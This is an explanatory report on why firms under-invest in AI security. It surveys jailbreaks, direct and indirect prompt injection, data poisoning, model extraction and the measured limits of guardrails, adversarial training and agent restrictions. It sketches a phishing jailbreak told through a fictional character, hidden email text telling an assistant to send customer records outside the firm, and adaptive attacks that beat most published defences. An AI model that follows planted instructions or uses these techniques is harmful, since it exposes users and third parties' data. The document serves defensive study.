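# Under-investment in security and adversarial robustness in commercial AI products

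## What are the attacks, the defences and the parties involved?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. It began as a research topic but now matters commercially, because companies sell AI systems that screen job applicants, answer customers, write software and handle email, and in each case someone stands to gain from making the system misbehave. Engineers can make these attacks harder, but the protections cost money and can make a product less accurate or less convenient, and no known combination stops every attack. A company that leaves some of them out may be careless or may be making a sensible choice.

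### The attacks

The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides AI systems into predictive ones, which classify or score things, and generative ones, which produce text, images or code. Both are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which an attacker crafts to make a system behave in a way its operator did not intend.

An attacker can fool a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, by making small changes to an ordinary input until the program puts it in the wrong category. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. NIST's cases include stop signs that vision software mistook for speed limit signs. Researchers usually find the right changes by calculating from the model's internal numbers how each change would affect its answer. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cautions that real attackers may not work that way. Similarly,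 Lohn and Hoffman (2022) noted in *Securing AI* that a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from recognition software can fail if one video frame shows the launcher from the wrong angle. The research literature therefore probably overstates the danger that attacks on classifiers pose to a typical business, although spammers have been trying to get past filters by cruder means for decades.

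Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made attacking easier, because the attacker only has to write something. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) repeats an example in which the user asks a chatbot to describe Bob, a character in a novel who works for Ticketmaster and is very convincing. The user then asks what marketing campaigns Bob might be running. When the user finally asks for Bob's email persuading Alice to send her credit card details, the chatbot writes a phishing email. Writing a forbidden request as verse has also worked on a variety of models.

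The attacker in a prompt injection need not be the user. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs, one of which contains invisible text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction, for instance by telling a shop's support bot that it is now in maintenance mode and should display the last customer's order. Direct injection resembles a jailbreak, but it typically overrides the rules of the company that built the shop's bot, whereas a jailbreak targets the restrictions on what the model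 will produce for anyone.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to plant an error in the model. A spammer might open hundreds of accounts with an email service and mark spam as legitimate, so that the service's filter learns to let it through.

Model extraction means copying a proprietary model, for example by sending it a very large number of questions through its ordinary interface and training another model on the answers. According to Rescorla, the American company Anthropic attributed more than 3 million such exchanges to its Chinese competitor Moonshot AI. Traffic on that scale is hard to spot, since OpenAI alone reportedly handled over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. Unlike the other attacks, extraction mainly harms the company best placed to prevent it.

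### An email assistant and the people around it

Suppose an insurance broker with 200 staff and records on 10,000 customers buys an AI assistant that reads staff email, searches the customer database and sends replies. An attacker emails an employee and, below the visible message, hides an instruction in white text on a white background to look up the customer records and send them to an outside address. When the employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, it processes the hidden text too and sends out the records, although nobody at the firm has clicked on a bad link or given away a password.

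The broker is invented, but the weakness has appeared in a real product. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), a public catalogue entry from June 2025 hosted by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but the entry is not evidence that anyone used the flaw to steal data. Attackers are trying the method, however. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. Barracuda's discovery does not show how often the assistants comply.

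Several parties stand between the attacker and the customers. The model provider trained the underlying model and sells access to it. The application vendor built the assistant on that model and sold it to the broker. The broker is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the product in its own work, and the employee who asked for the summary is the user. The 10,000 customers are third parties who had no part in the purchase, and most of them will not know that the assistant exists.

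One company can hold more than one of these positions. Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a software company that creates an AI system and runs it in-house counts as both a "developer" and a "system operator". The code also uses "developer" for both model providers and application vendors. The difference between them matters in the broker's case, because the vendor may be able to do very little about the model. A company that only resells other people's models is likely to fall outside the code.

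The losses from the hostile email fall very unevenly:

- The customers lose their privacy, and some lose money and time to fraudsters who now hold their dates of birth and policy numbers.
- The broker pays to investigate, to write to 10,000 people, and in whatever business it loses afterwards.
- The vendor may lose the broker's account, and perhaps a few others if the story gets out.
- The model provider loses close to nothing.
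- The employee may get the blame, for having asked for a summary.

Courts, contracts and regulators can move some of these losses from one party to another. Without them, the losses fall in the order listed, and the parties listed first were generally the least able to change the product.

### Why a patch is rarely the answer

When someone discovers a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer finds the mistake and changes a few lines of code, and the maker releases the corrected version as a patch. Anyone who installs the patch is safe from that flaw.

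An AI model has no single line of code to correct, because its behaviour comes from its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, notes that a fix may require retraining the model, which can be expensive and can make it worse at its normal work, and that sometimes no fix is feasible. Lohn and Hoffman describe how OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided that it did not justify spending an estimated $4.6 million to correct the dataset and retrain. They add that a defence against one type of attack can leave a model more exposed to another. Many customers also run versions adapted to their own data, so a flaw in one copy may be absent from another.

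It is hard even to confirm that a fix has worked. Rescorla points out that many models do not always respond the same way to the same input, and that good behaviour in testing does not guarantee good behaviour later. Musser and colleagues found deep uncertainty over what counts as a flaw. For example, a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be attacking the system or may just be keeping the sun out of their eyes.

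David C argues that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Web developers can prevent SQL injection by writing database queries so that the software never treats what a visitor types as a command. A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make injection harder by training a model to give priority to its operator's instructions or by marking outside text as data, but neither method puts a firm boundary inside the model. The practical advice is therefore to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage, and not to use a language model for jobs where a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

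So companies knowingly keep flawed systems running, as Musser and colleagues expected. That is not in itself a sign of neglect, and an assessment of AI security has to consider all the protections around a model.

### The protections, and who can take them

| Protection | What it does | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks, together with the right responses. | Model provider, or a vendor that retrains the model for its product |
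| Guardrail | A separate filter inspects what goes into or comes out of the model and blocks what looks harmful. | Model provider, vendor or deployer |
| Limits on an agent (an AI system that takes actions) | The agent gets only the data and tools that its task needs. | Vendor builds the controls, deployer sets them |
| Human confirmation | The agent waits for a person's approval before a risky step, such as sending files outside the firm. | Vendor builds it, deployer requires it, user does the checking |
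| Logging | The system records inputs, outputs and actions, so that staff can notice or reconstruct an attack. | Vendor builds it, deployer keeps and reads the logs |
| Outside testing | Independent specialists attack the product and report what worked. | Model provider, vendor or deployer |
| Channel for reporting flaws | The company publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy: how outsiders may report flaws and which flaws it accepts. | Model provider, vendor or deployer |

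Limits on what the agent can do would be the broker's most effective defence. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between two developers: a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails the broker has no right to search the customer database, so the assistant should be unable to search it while reading the stranger's email. The rule would have stopped the theft, but it would also have removed much of what the broker was paying for, since the firm wanted an assistant that could read a customer's question and look up the answer.

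The other protections are weaker here, but less inconvenient. A filter that blocks known attack phrases fails when an attacker rewords them, and there are endless ways to do so. Confirmation works if employees read what they are approving, even on the fortieth request of the day. Logs mostly help after an attack, but they can give earlier warning if someone checks them, because an attacker usually has to try several times and the logs show repeated failed attempts to use the assistant's tools.

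No single party can take all of these measures. The model provider cannot set the assistant's permissions because it knows nothing about the broker's database, and the broker cannot retrain the model. Lohn and Hoffman predicted in 2022 that responsibility would shift from vendors towards users for this reason, and that organisations might need larger security teams. A 200-person firm may not have a security team. The customers have the most personal stake in the outcome, but they cannot take any of the measures in the table.

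### What counts as too little

A complaint that a company has too little AI security needs a standard of comparison, and people use several.

Known good practice is the easiest defence to apply. The nearest thing to an agreed list is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies. ETSI requires companies to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs, test it before release, log what the system and its users do, and publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. It recommends, but does not require, independent testers and the means for human oversight. Developers must provide security patches "where possible", which allows for the difficulties described above.

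Most surveys measure security against a list of this kind. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, for example, 43% of micro businesses required two-factor authentication, up from 35% a year earlier, while the share of small businesses carrying out cyber security risk assessments fell from 48% to 41%. These figures measure how many firms have a control, not whether the firms without it would have been better off buying it. A florist who uses a chatbot to draft captions can reasonably do without independent testers.

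A company may also spend less on security than is best for the company itself, stopping when another pound would still save it more than a pound in expected losses. The broker's managers may not have been told that hidden text in an email could steer their assistant. Or the vendor may have known how poorly the product resisted attack while the broker had no way to find out, which economists call information asymmetry. Better information should correct mistakes like these.

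It will not help where the firm has calculated its own costs correctly but left out other people's losses. In deciding whether to pay for tighter controls, the broker weighs what a theft would cost it. It has less reason to weigh its customers' losses, except to the extent that they would leave or the law would make it pay. Those losses are an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on someone who had no part in it. Counting everyone's losses would usually justify more protection. Economists call this shortfall, measured against what would be best for everyone affected, under-provision. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), from the US Council of Economic Advisers, applied the argument to cybersecurity in general and described the resulting underinvestment as rational for the firm.

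A successful attack does not by itself show under-provision. Protection has costs too, including the time staff spend approving emails, and past some point more of it would cost everyone together more than it saved. Following the list does not guarantee enough protection either. ETSI has operators choose controls for the risks they identify, taking into account cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance", so the broker could comply on that point and still ignore its customers' losses. To show under-provision, an investigator would have to know what a control costs, how many attacks it stops, and who bears the loss when one gets through.

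## How much protection do firms that use AI have?

The best count of firms that protect their AI systems comes from the UK government's annual cyber security breaches survey, which first included a section on AI in its 2025/2026 edition. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos questioned the person most responsible for cyber security at each of 2,112 UK businesses. In micro businesses, which have fewer than ten staff, that was often the owner or chief executive.

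Of these businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it, a total of 31%. Within this group, 24% had practices or processes to manage the security risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some in the next 12 months, and 31% had no plans to do so. Ipsos also surveyed 1,085 charities and got much the same answers.

The 24% figure probably understates protection among firms that use AI, because the group includes firms that do not yet have any AI to protect. Firms with practices for protecting AI make up a little over 7% of all businesses (24% of 31%). If all of them already used AI, they would be about 35% of the businesses that had adopted it. The true share among users is probably between 24% and 35%. For comparison, 30% of all businesses had carried out a cyber security risk assessment in the previous year, so firms do not seem to treat AI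 much worse than the rest of their computing.

Larger firms are more likely to have adopted AI (39% of medium and 45% of large businesses). The survey report does not break down AI security practices by firm size, but large firms do much better on general security. For example, 84% of them had trained staff in cyber security in the past year, compared with 14% of micro businesses.

### The 2024 survey and why the numbers differ

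Two years earlier, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had commissioned a survey that produced a higher figure. For the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), IFF Research conducted 350 telephone interviews, only with businesses that used AI or planned to, in sectors such as manufacturing, finance, health and utilities.

| | 2024 survey | 2025/2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | January to February 2024 | August to December 2025 |
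| Firms that answered the question on AI security practices | 239 firms already using AI | The 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI |
| Had practices | 40% | 24% |
| Did not have practices | 47%, and a further 13% were unsure | 38% planned them within a year, 31% had no plans |

The drop from 40% to 24% does not show that firms have become more careless. The 2024 question went only to firms using AI. IFF deliberately interviewed a disproportionate number of medium and large businesses, and did not weight the results because the sample was too small. DSIT warns that its 2024 results do not represent the business population. Among micro businesses in that survey, 31% had such practices. IFF also completed interviews with 3% of the businesses it called, or 16% of those that gave a definite answer, and firms that care about security may have been more willing to spend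 15 minutes talking about it.

A bigger problem is that nobody checked what the firms meant by a "practice". The interviewers asked 150 firms that had practices, or intended to have them, to describe them. The most common answer, from 27%, was "firewalls for AI", which might mean a guardrail or the network firewall that the firm already had. A network firewall would have let the hostile email through to the insurance broker's assistant. Another 19% mentioned keeping personal data from third parties, and smaller numbers mentioned passwords, usage policies or an outside provider. The results list no answers about limiting what the AI system could reach or testing it against attacks. 29% could not say what their practices were or would be.

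So the share of firms protected against adversarial inputs is probably well below 40%. But the 40% figure can also understate protection, since a firm that tightly controls who and what can open its customer database has partly protected its AI assistant, whether or not it thinks of this as AI security.

### Why buyers go without

The interviewers in 2024 also asked firms that had no AI security practices, or did not intend to have any, for their reasons. The answers were scattered:

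- 14% had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it.
- 14% did not use AI for anything sensitive.
- 11% said that they did not use AI widely enough to warrant specific measures.
- 10% said that their general cyber security practices covered it.

The first of these reasons is a lack of information. The other three could be sound judgments, depending on the firm. A florist who says nothing sensitive goes into the chatbot may be right and a broker who says so may be wrong, but their survey answers would look the same. Cost is not among the reasons DSIT reports.

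Of the firms that had bought a ready-made AI product, 31% had specific security practices, compared with 63% of those that had paid someone to develop a system for them, although only 35 firms were in the second group. Ready-made software was also the most common way to get AI. One explanation for the gap is that commissioning a system forces a firm to discuss what the system should and should not do, while subscribing to a chatbot does not. Another is that firms that commission systems are larger or have more at stake. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

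Buyers also expect little of sellers on security. IFF asked all 350 firms whether they expected AI companies to build specific security features into their models and systems, and 39% said no while 33% were unsure. The most common positive answer was data protection and privacy, from 11%, and only 2% mentioned protection against hacking.

The gaps in protection partly reflect how firms buy any software. In the 2025/2026 survey, 22% of businesses considered cyber security to a large extent when buying software and 12% did not consider it at all. The largest group, 38%, said it was not a major concern because they bought from established companies. Only 15% had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. One medium-sized wholesaler told the UK government's researchers about a new customer database that did not support multi-factor authentication, the extra login step that stops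 a thief who has only the password. The firm's security contact had raised this beforehand, "but it still didn't stop us adopting it".

Relying on an established supplier is sensible if the supplier has secured its product, but some firms cannot tell whether it has. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study of people in industry, reports that firms could not assure clients that their AI systems were secure because they had no assurance about their vendors' security. Some interviewees also felt that security was not advancing as quickly as the technology.

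### What developers knew about attacks

Academic researchers have mostly studied the people who build machine learning systems, starting before chatbots were common. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. Most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems, according to the summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and concluded that a key obstacle was lack of exposure to attacks and to the tools for dealing with them. An earlier study of small companies by Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners often did not distinguish ordinary security problems from attacks on the model itself.

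The largest of these studies, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), anonymously surveyed 139 people, mainly machine learning engineers, researchers and data scientists, recruited through the team's own contacts and online communities. While 82% said they knew about machine learning, only 35% said they knew about security and 29% about attacks on machine learning. Respondents reported some real attacks, which used poisoned training data or inputs altered to fool a model, but they worried more about familiar problems such as access control.

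Grosse and colleagues also found that organisations had more protections if they had been exposed to attacks or expected to become a target. Respondents who dismissed a type of attack as irrelevant often said that how their system worked or where it ran made the attack infeasible. An engineer whose model scores sensor readings inside a factory, and never processes anything written by an outsider, has good reason to spend money on other things.

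On the other hand, people who knew more about these attacks rated them as more worrying, which suggests that some of the unconcerned were uninformed. In a survey of professionals by Kakkad and colleagues, those with a background in security were also more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone made no detectable difference. About two-thirds of respondents thought the main drawback of adopting security practices would be lower model accuracy. The survey had only 12 respondents, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so it is weak evidence on its own. It is also unclear whether knowing about attacks makes people worry, since people who already worry about them are more likely to study them.

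By 2026 ignorance had become a weaker explanation, at least among specialists. In August OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published the third version of its list of the top ten risks in applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, although relatively few incidents had been recorded. These practitioners are not typical of people who build products, and even less typical of people who buy them. The low number of recorded incidents may also help to explain why a manager who has heard of prompt injection does nothing about it.

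### Teams that build agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines a survey of 86 deployed AI agents with case studies of 20 of them. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, meaning that the agent works reliably, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The teams interviewed said they put quality and correctness before security. In the survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

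The same teams had put their agents under tight limits, so this may not be neglect. Of the deployed agents, 68% took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent, for example, always looked up a customer's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them, and another had the same access rights as the employee using it. Agents that served outside customers were particularly restricted. They could access only chosen documents and needed human approval at critical steps.

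The developers adopted most of these limits because their agents made mistakes, and they regarded security as a by-product of the design. They were largely right, since an agent that cannot delete files will not do so by accident or because an attacker tells it to. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends the same kind of limits against prompt injection. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of twelve companies, similarly found that whether a tool went into regular use depended more on whether the company could limit what the agent saw and produced than on how capable the agent was.

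Limits chosen for reliability leave gaps, though. A read-only assistant can still leak secrets if it reads both confidential files and text from strangers and has any way to send its answers outside. Engineers who are guarding against accidents have no reason to look for that combination, because the danger comes from attackers who hide instructions in text such as emails. The company's own employees were the users of 52% of the agents, which reduces the exposure, although the broker's assistant was also internal. Testing is also limited. In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no formal set of test tasks and relied on methods such as user feedback and monitoring. A team with no standard test of whether its agent does its job is unlikely to have one for whether the agent withstands attacks.

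A second problem is that this protection may not last. If the limits exist because agents are unreliable, developers will want to relax them as agents improve, whether or not the agents have become harder to manipulate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes the pressure on one of the main limits, human approval. It examined 21 agent systems in commercial use, 26 security plugins and 59 academic papers as of April 2026, and argued that users had to choose between approving so many requests that they stopped considering them carefully and letting the agent run without control. It also found that researchers favoured defences that companies had not deployed, and did little work on the ones that companies had. If this is right, low uptake of academic defences is poor evidence that companies neglect security, because some of those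 defences may not suit a working product.

### What the suppliers of AI security say

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), published in July, is the first UK survey of the companies that sell protection, and it covers their views on demand. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Pye Tait Consulting questioned 50 of the UK's estimated 111 suppliers of AI security services, as well as 200 suppliers of software security.

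The suppliers rated their clients' interest in AI security over the previous six to twelve months on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.9 for help with secure design, 7.2 for secure development, and 6.2 for everything after release. The averages from software security suppliers were between 5.8 and 6.2. Clients were moderately interested in AI security, slightly more than in software security. The scores probably overstate interest among firms in general, because a business that has never thought about AI security is unlikely to hire a company that sells it.

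Pye Tait asked for the reasons behind low interest only where a supplier had given a score of 5 or below. Suppliers mostly said that security was not a priority for the client, that clients underestimated the likelihood or damage of a breach, and that clients thought their existing measures were enough. DSIT advises caution because so few AI security suppliers answered this question, and their answers are second-hand accounts of what clients think. Suppliers mostly attributed high interest to fear of a data breach, but also to fear of disruption or attacks through the supply chain, and to regulation.

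Security suppliers have an obvious reason to believe that their customers underestimate danger, but the UK government's breaches survey gives the customers some support. Among businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the 95th percentile was only £4,000. Most of these incidents were phishing emails, and the figures exclude unnoticed attacks and losses that fell on the firms' customers. Even so, a small business that expects a breach to cost it very little may be about right.

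About 70% of the AI security suppliers in Pye Tait's study said that substantially more demand from clients would encourage them to offer more services, and 51% said that legislation would. Pye Tait had asked only what non-financial support would make suppliers expand their range, which ruled out subsidies and tax breaks, so the figures don't show what would make clients want more security. The first figure is unsurprising, since businesses sell more when customers want more. The support for legislation is more informative, but suppliers would gain from a law that required firms to secure their AI, because many firms would have to hire them. Individual suppliers suggested that procurement rules could require buyers to follow the government's code of practice, or that insurers could insist on certain protections.

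Some of what the suppliers reported reflects badly on them, which makes it more believable. Smaller suppliers typically offered only one or two AI security services, most often penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's system. Services for AI systems already in use were limited. About one in six suppliers offered nothing to help clients keep an AI system updated and patched, and a few said their services were still at the proof-of-concept stage. A firm that decided to buy more protection might therefore have had trouble finding it.

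The suppliers put the average annual cost to a client at zero for 35% of their AI security services and at £50,000 or more for 37%. In software security, 39% of services cost less than £5,000 a year and only 7% cost £50,000 or more. DSIT concluded from the variety of prices that cost was unlikely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That seems optimistic, since £50,000 a year might be the salary of one employee at a 200-person insurance broker. The free services may be useful, or they may be an introduction to the expensive ones, and the study has no information on how well either kind works.

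### How much firms spend

This evidence is not enough to calculate how much firms spend on protection. The two government surveys of businesses covered practices, not spending. The suppliers' prices are given only in broad bands, without the number of clients who paid them.

A spending total would also need careful interpretation, because firms don't buy much of the protection described above. When a team makes its agent read-only, it spends engineering time and its customers go without some features, but the firm's accounts don't record this as security spending. Sales of AI security products would leave out this kind of protection but include guardrails that firms bought and never switched on. They would also combine spending by model providers, application vendors and deployers.

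## What do defences cost, and how much do they stop?

Better figures exist for individual defences. Researchers have measured how many attacks they stop, how much extra computing they need, and how much usefulness is lost, for example when a filter blocks harmless emails. Most of the recent measurements concern prompt injection against agents. Researchers often make them in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent does tasks such as paying bills and booking travel while an attacker plants instructions in the text the agent reads.

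The results depend heavily on the attacker. AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks, and a defence can stop nearly all of them by learning to spot their wording. An adaptive attacker works out what the defence looks for and rewrites the attack until it gets through.

### Training a model to resist attacks

Adversarial training began with classifiers. In ordinary training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it makes fewer mistakes on a set of examples. In adversarial training, the developer looks for the small change to each example that would do most to mislead the model, and then adjusts the model so that it gets the changed example right. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2018:

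$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \right]$$

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, y is the correct answer, and f is the model, whose internal numbers are θ. L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes L as large as possible. The developer picks θ to make the average (E) of these worst-case values of L as small as possible.

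The developer has to repeat the search for the worst change throughout training, which takes a lot of computing. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the amount at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. The method also usually makes the model less accurate when nobody is attacking it. Classifiers rely partly on fragile clues that tend to accompany the right answer, and this training teaches the model to ignore them.

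Raff and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy is worth giving up. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 95% of normal inputs, 1% of all inputs are attacks, and every attack fools it. If a successful attack does no more damage than an ordinary mistake, a robust model has to be right at least 94.05% of the time to be worth having, even if its training is free. But attacks can do far more damage than mistakes. For example, a customer who gets a loan in error may return the money, while a fraudster will not. If an attack does ten times as much damage as a mistake, the required accuracy falls to about 86% under the same formula.

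The method suits photographs, which an attacker can change only slightly before people notice, but not emails, in which an attacker can write anything. Developers of language models have therefore trained them on collections of attack texts, hoping the models will also resist attacks they have not seen.

Meta SecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 that researchers trained to ignore instructions in outside data. Only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) raised the success rate to 96% by using a program to rewrite the attacks until they worked.

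Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team tailored its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. It also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search program succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much that would cost. A firm that faces only opportunistic attackers would do better than these figures suggest.

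The training does not seem to have made Meta SecAlign less useful. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder set of 60 tasks, and with no attacks Meta SecAlign completed 55% of them, compared with 10% for the ordinary Llama 3.3. This kind of training can therefore cause little loss of usefulness in language models, but training on a fixed collection of attacks does not make them robust enough. Nasr and colleagues point out that image researchers had already found that adversarial training worked only when the developer generated new attacks during training, as in the formula, and even then only against attacks of the same kind. In 2026 Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to language models with GPT-Red, in which one model keeps attacking another to make it more robust.

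The newest models resist prompt injection better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested four of Google's Gemini models, without the separate filters that Google normally places around them, and three open models. Groups of AI agents had up to 320 attempts to attack each model in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon held out in 66 scenarios, while each of the other models held out in ten or fewer.

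This result depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario when a smaller Gemini model attacked it, but in 87 scenarios when the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. A product can therefore become less secure without changing, because attackers get access to better models.

The scenarios may also exaggerate the danger. The attacker's goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises theft. A model that follows these harmless instructions might still refuse to send out customer records.

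Attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, used as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A firm might notice a hundred hostile emails, but an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it first.

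### Filters and reminders

The cheapest defences add text to the model's input and cost almost nothing. A developer can mark outside text with special symbols (spotlighting) or repeat the user's request after it (sandwiching). As few as 1% of fixed attacks succeeded against these defences in AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which were tailored to the defences, succeeded more than 95% of the time.

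At the insurance broker, a guardrail would check each email before the assistant received it. Many guardrails are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. When the guardrail classifies a passage as an attack, it removes the passage or withholds the whole email.

Small guardrails need little computing, but *Beyond guardrails*, a post by the software company Red Hat, argues that attackers can hide instructions from them in puzzles or role-play that only the larger model behind them can decode. A guardrail as powerful as the main model would not have this weakness, but it would make every request slower and more expensive. Another defence, MELON, runs the main model twice on each task and compares the actions it attempts, which roughly doubles the computing. Nasr and colleagues still got past it 76% of the time, and 95% when they used their knowledge of how it worked.

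The bigger drawback of guardrails is that they block harmless text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with five models. Two of the guardrails, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced the share of tasks that agents finished by between a quarter and a half, even when nobody was attacking. The outside text that agents read contains many legitimate instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, and a filter that looks for instructions will remove many of them.

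Nasr and colleagues got past the guardrails ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Combining several guardrails did not solve the problem. But their search program could see how confident the guardrail was after each attempt, which few real attackers could. Ma and colleagues allowed their attacker only six rounds of rewriting and told it just whether each attack had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 52% of these attacks succeeded with no defence, 28% against PIGuard and 15% against ProtectAI.

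A guardrail stops many attacks by people with limited time and information, but few by determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that guardrails are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A guardrail may be good value for a firm that mainly receives mass-produced phishing emails, provided the firm can tolerate some legitimate messages being blocked.

Guardrails did worst on tasks in which the user let outside text decide what to do, such as completing everything on an online to-do list. On these tasks, which are also the ones people most want an agent for, 54% of Ma and colleagues' attacks got past PIGuard, compared with 17% when the user had specified the action and its details. If the agent has been told to take its jobs from outside text, an attacker does not need to write anything that looks like a command.

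### Limiting what the agent can do

Other designs assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and use ordinary software to control what it can do next. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose that someone at the broker asks the assistant to send a renewal letter to the address in a customer's file. CaMeL works roughly as follows:

1. A model turns the request into a short program, which opens the file, finds the address and sends the letter. It uses only the employee's words and has not yet seen any outside text.
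2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time and labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
3. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules, and blocks the action if it breaks one.

An instruction hidden in the file cannot add a step, because the program is already fixed. It could still supply a false address. The labels guard against this by letting a rule forbid the assistant from sending anything to an address found in a file that strangers can edit.

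In AgentDojo, agents with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for undefended agents, and none of the attacks that the design covers succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, and that developers have to rebuild existing agents to use it. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that some information can still leak through what the program does rather than what it sends.

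A loss of seven percentage points would be modest, but AgentDojo makes the design look better than it is. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan after seeing outside text. If the broker's employee asks the assistant to handle whatever customers have written in about, nobody can write the program in advance. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn are of this kind, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow. The results below are for agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a fixed attack.

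| Defence | Tasks finished when nobody attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Sandwiching | 63% | 31% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 (guardrail) | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard (guardrail) | 10% | 2% |
| ProtectAI (guardrail) | 0% | 1% |
| DRIFT (plan that a model can revise) | 30% | 1% |
| Progent (rules on which tools the agent may use) | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL (fixed program) | 0% | 0% |

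Every defence that stopped nearly all the attacks also kept the agent from doing much of its work, which in itself makes an agent harder to hijack. Although PromptGuard 2 looks harmless in the table, agents using it finished only 21% of tasks under attack, because it discarded whole documents when it found an attack in them. Differences of a few percentage points mean little because a single task accounts for almost two.

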